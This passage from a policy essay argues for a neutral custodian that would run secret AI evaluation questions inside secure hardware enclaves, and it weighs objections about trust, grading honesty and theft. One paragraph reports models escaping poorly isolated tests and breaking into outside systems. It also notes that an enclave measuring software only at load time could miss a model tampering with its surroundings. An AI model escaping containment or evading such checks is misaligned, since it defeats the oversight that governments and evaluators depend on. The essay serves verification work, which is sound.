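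The reply is less convincing for the largest models. The pilot used one graphics chip, while a leading model may need many working together, and Trask and colleagues leave that case for future work. In the meantime, the custodian could take an enclave and its questions to the developer's data centre, since a few hundred questions are much easier to move than a huge model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping a model's weights at a few monitored sites that are secure even against insiders, which would suit such visits. The custodian's staff would have to guard the machine throughout the visit, because researchers have found physical attacks on enclaves.

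Governments would object that they could not check a result without seeing the questions. A state would suspect the graders if its own company failed or a rival's passed. Attestation helps, but the enclave chips in the pilot came from American companies, and China might not trust them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' chips so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But a flaw in any one of the chips could expose the model and the questions. A custodian could avoid this by comparing the chips using public questions and a downloadable model, neither of which is secret.

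Governments could also test the custodian. A state could submit the same model twice under different names, making a tiny, harmless change to the second copy to give it a new hash. With 80 questions in each test, the two scores should usually differ by no more than about 15 percentage points. A larger gap would suggest careless or dishonest grading. The OPCW does something similar when it hides control samples among real ones. Graders from rival countries could also check the grading, as they do in the OPCW's proficiency tests.

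None of this is as convincing as reading the questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks that would protect company and state secrets, but also lists unsolved research problems. Still, most governments now have no independent result at all. The UN panel calls the institutions that should provide such assessments "embryonic".

The third objection is that a central store would attract thieves. It would, since Russian officers parked outside the OPCW with equipment for intercepting its network. The model under test may be a threat too. In October 2026 about 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards, after models had escaped from poorly isolated tests and broken into outside systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Trask and colleagues speculate that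 an enclave would stop if a model tampered with its surroundings, because the hash would no longer match. But the enclave measures software when it loads, so it might miss a later change unless it measured again. Keeping the computer off outside networks is a more dependable precaution.

The custodian could also keep the questions and the answers in separate vaults with separate staff. A multiple-choice answer key is just a list of letters, which is useless without the questions. Separation would protect a grading guide less, because the guide may make sense on its own.

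A central store makes most sense as a replacement for copies that already exist. If five institutes each hold a copy of the same test, and each copy has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 4.9%. A single custodian that replaced them would be safer as long as its own risk was below 4.9%, even if it attracted more attackers than any one institute. But if the institutes kept their copies and the custodian added a sixth with the same 1% risk, the chance would rise to about 5.9%. Governments should therefore require institutes to delete their copies when they hand the material over, although nobody could prove that they had done so.
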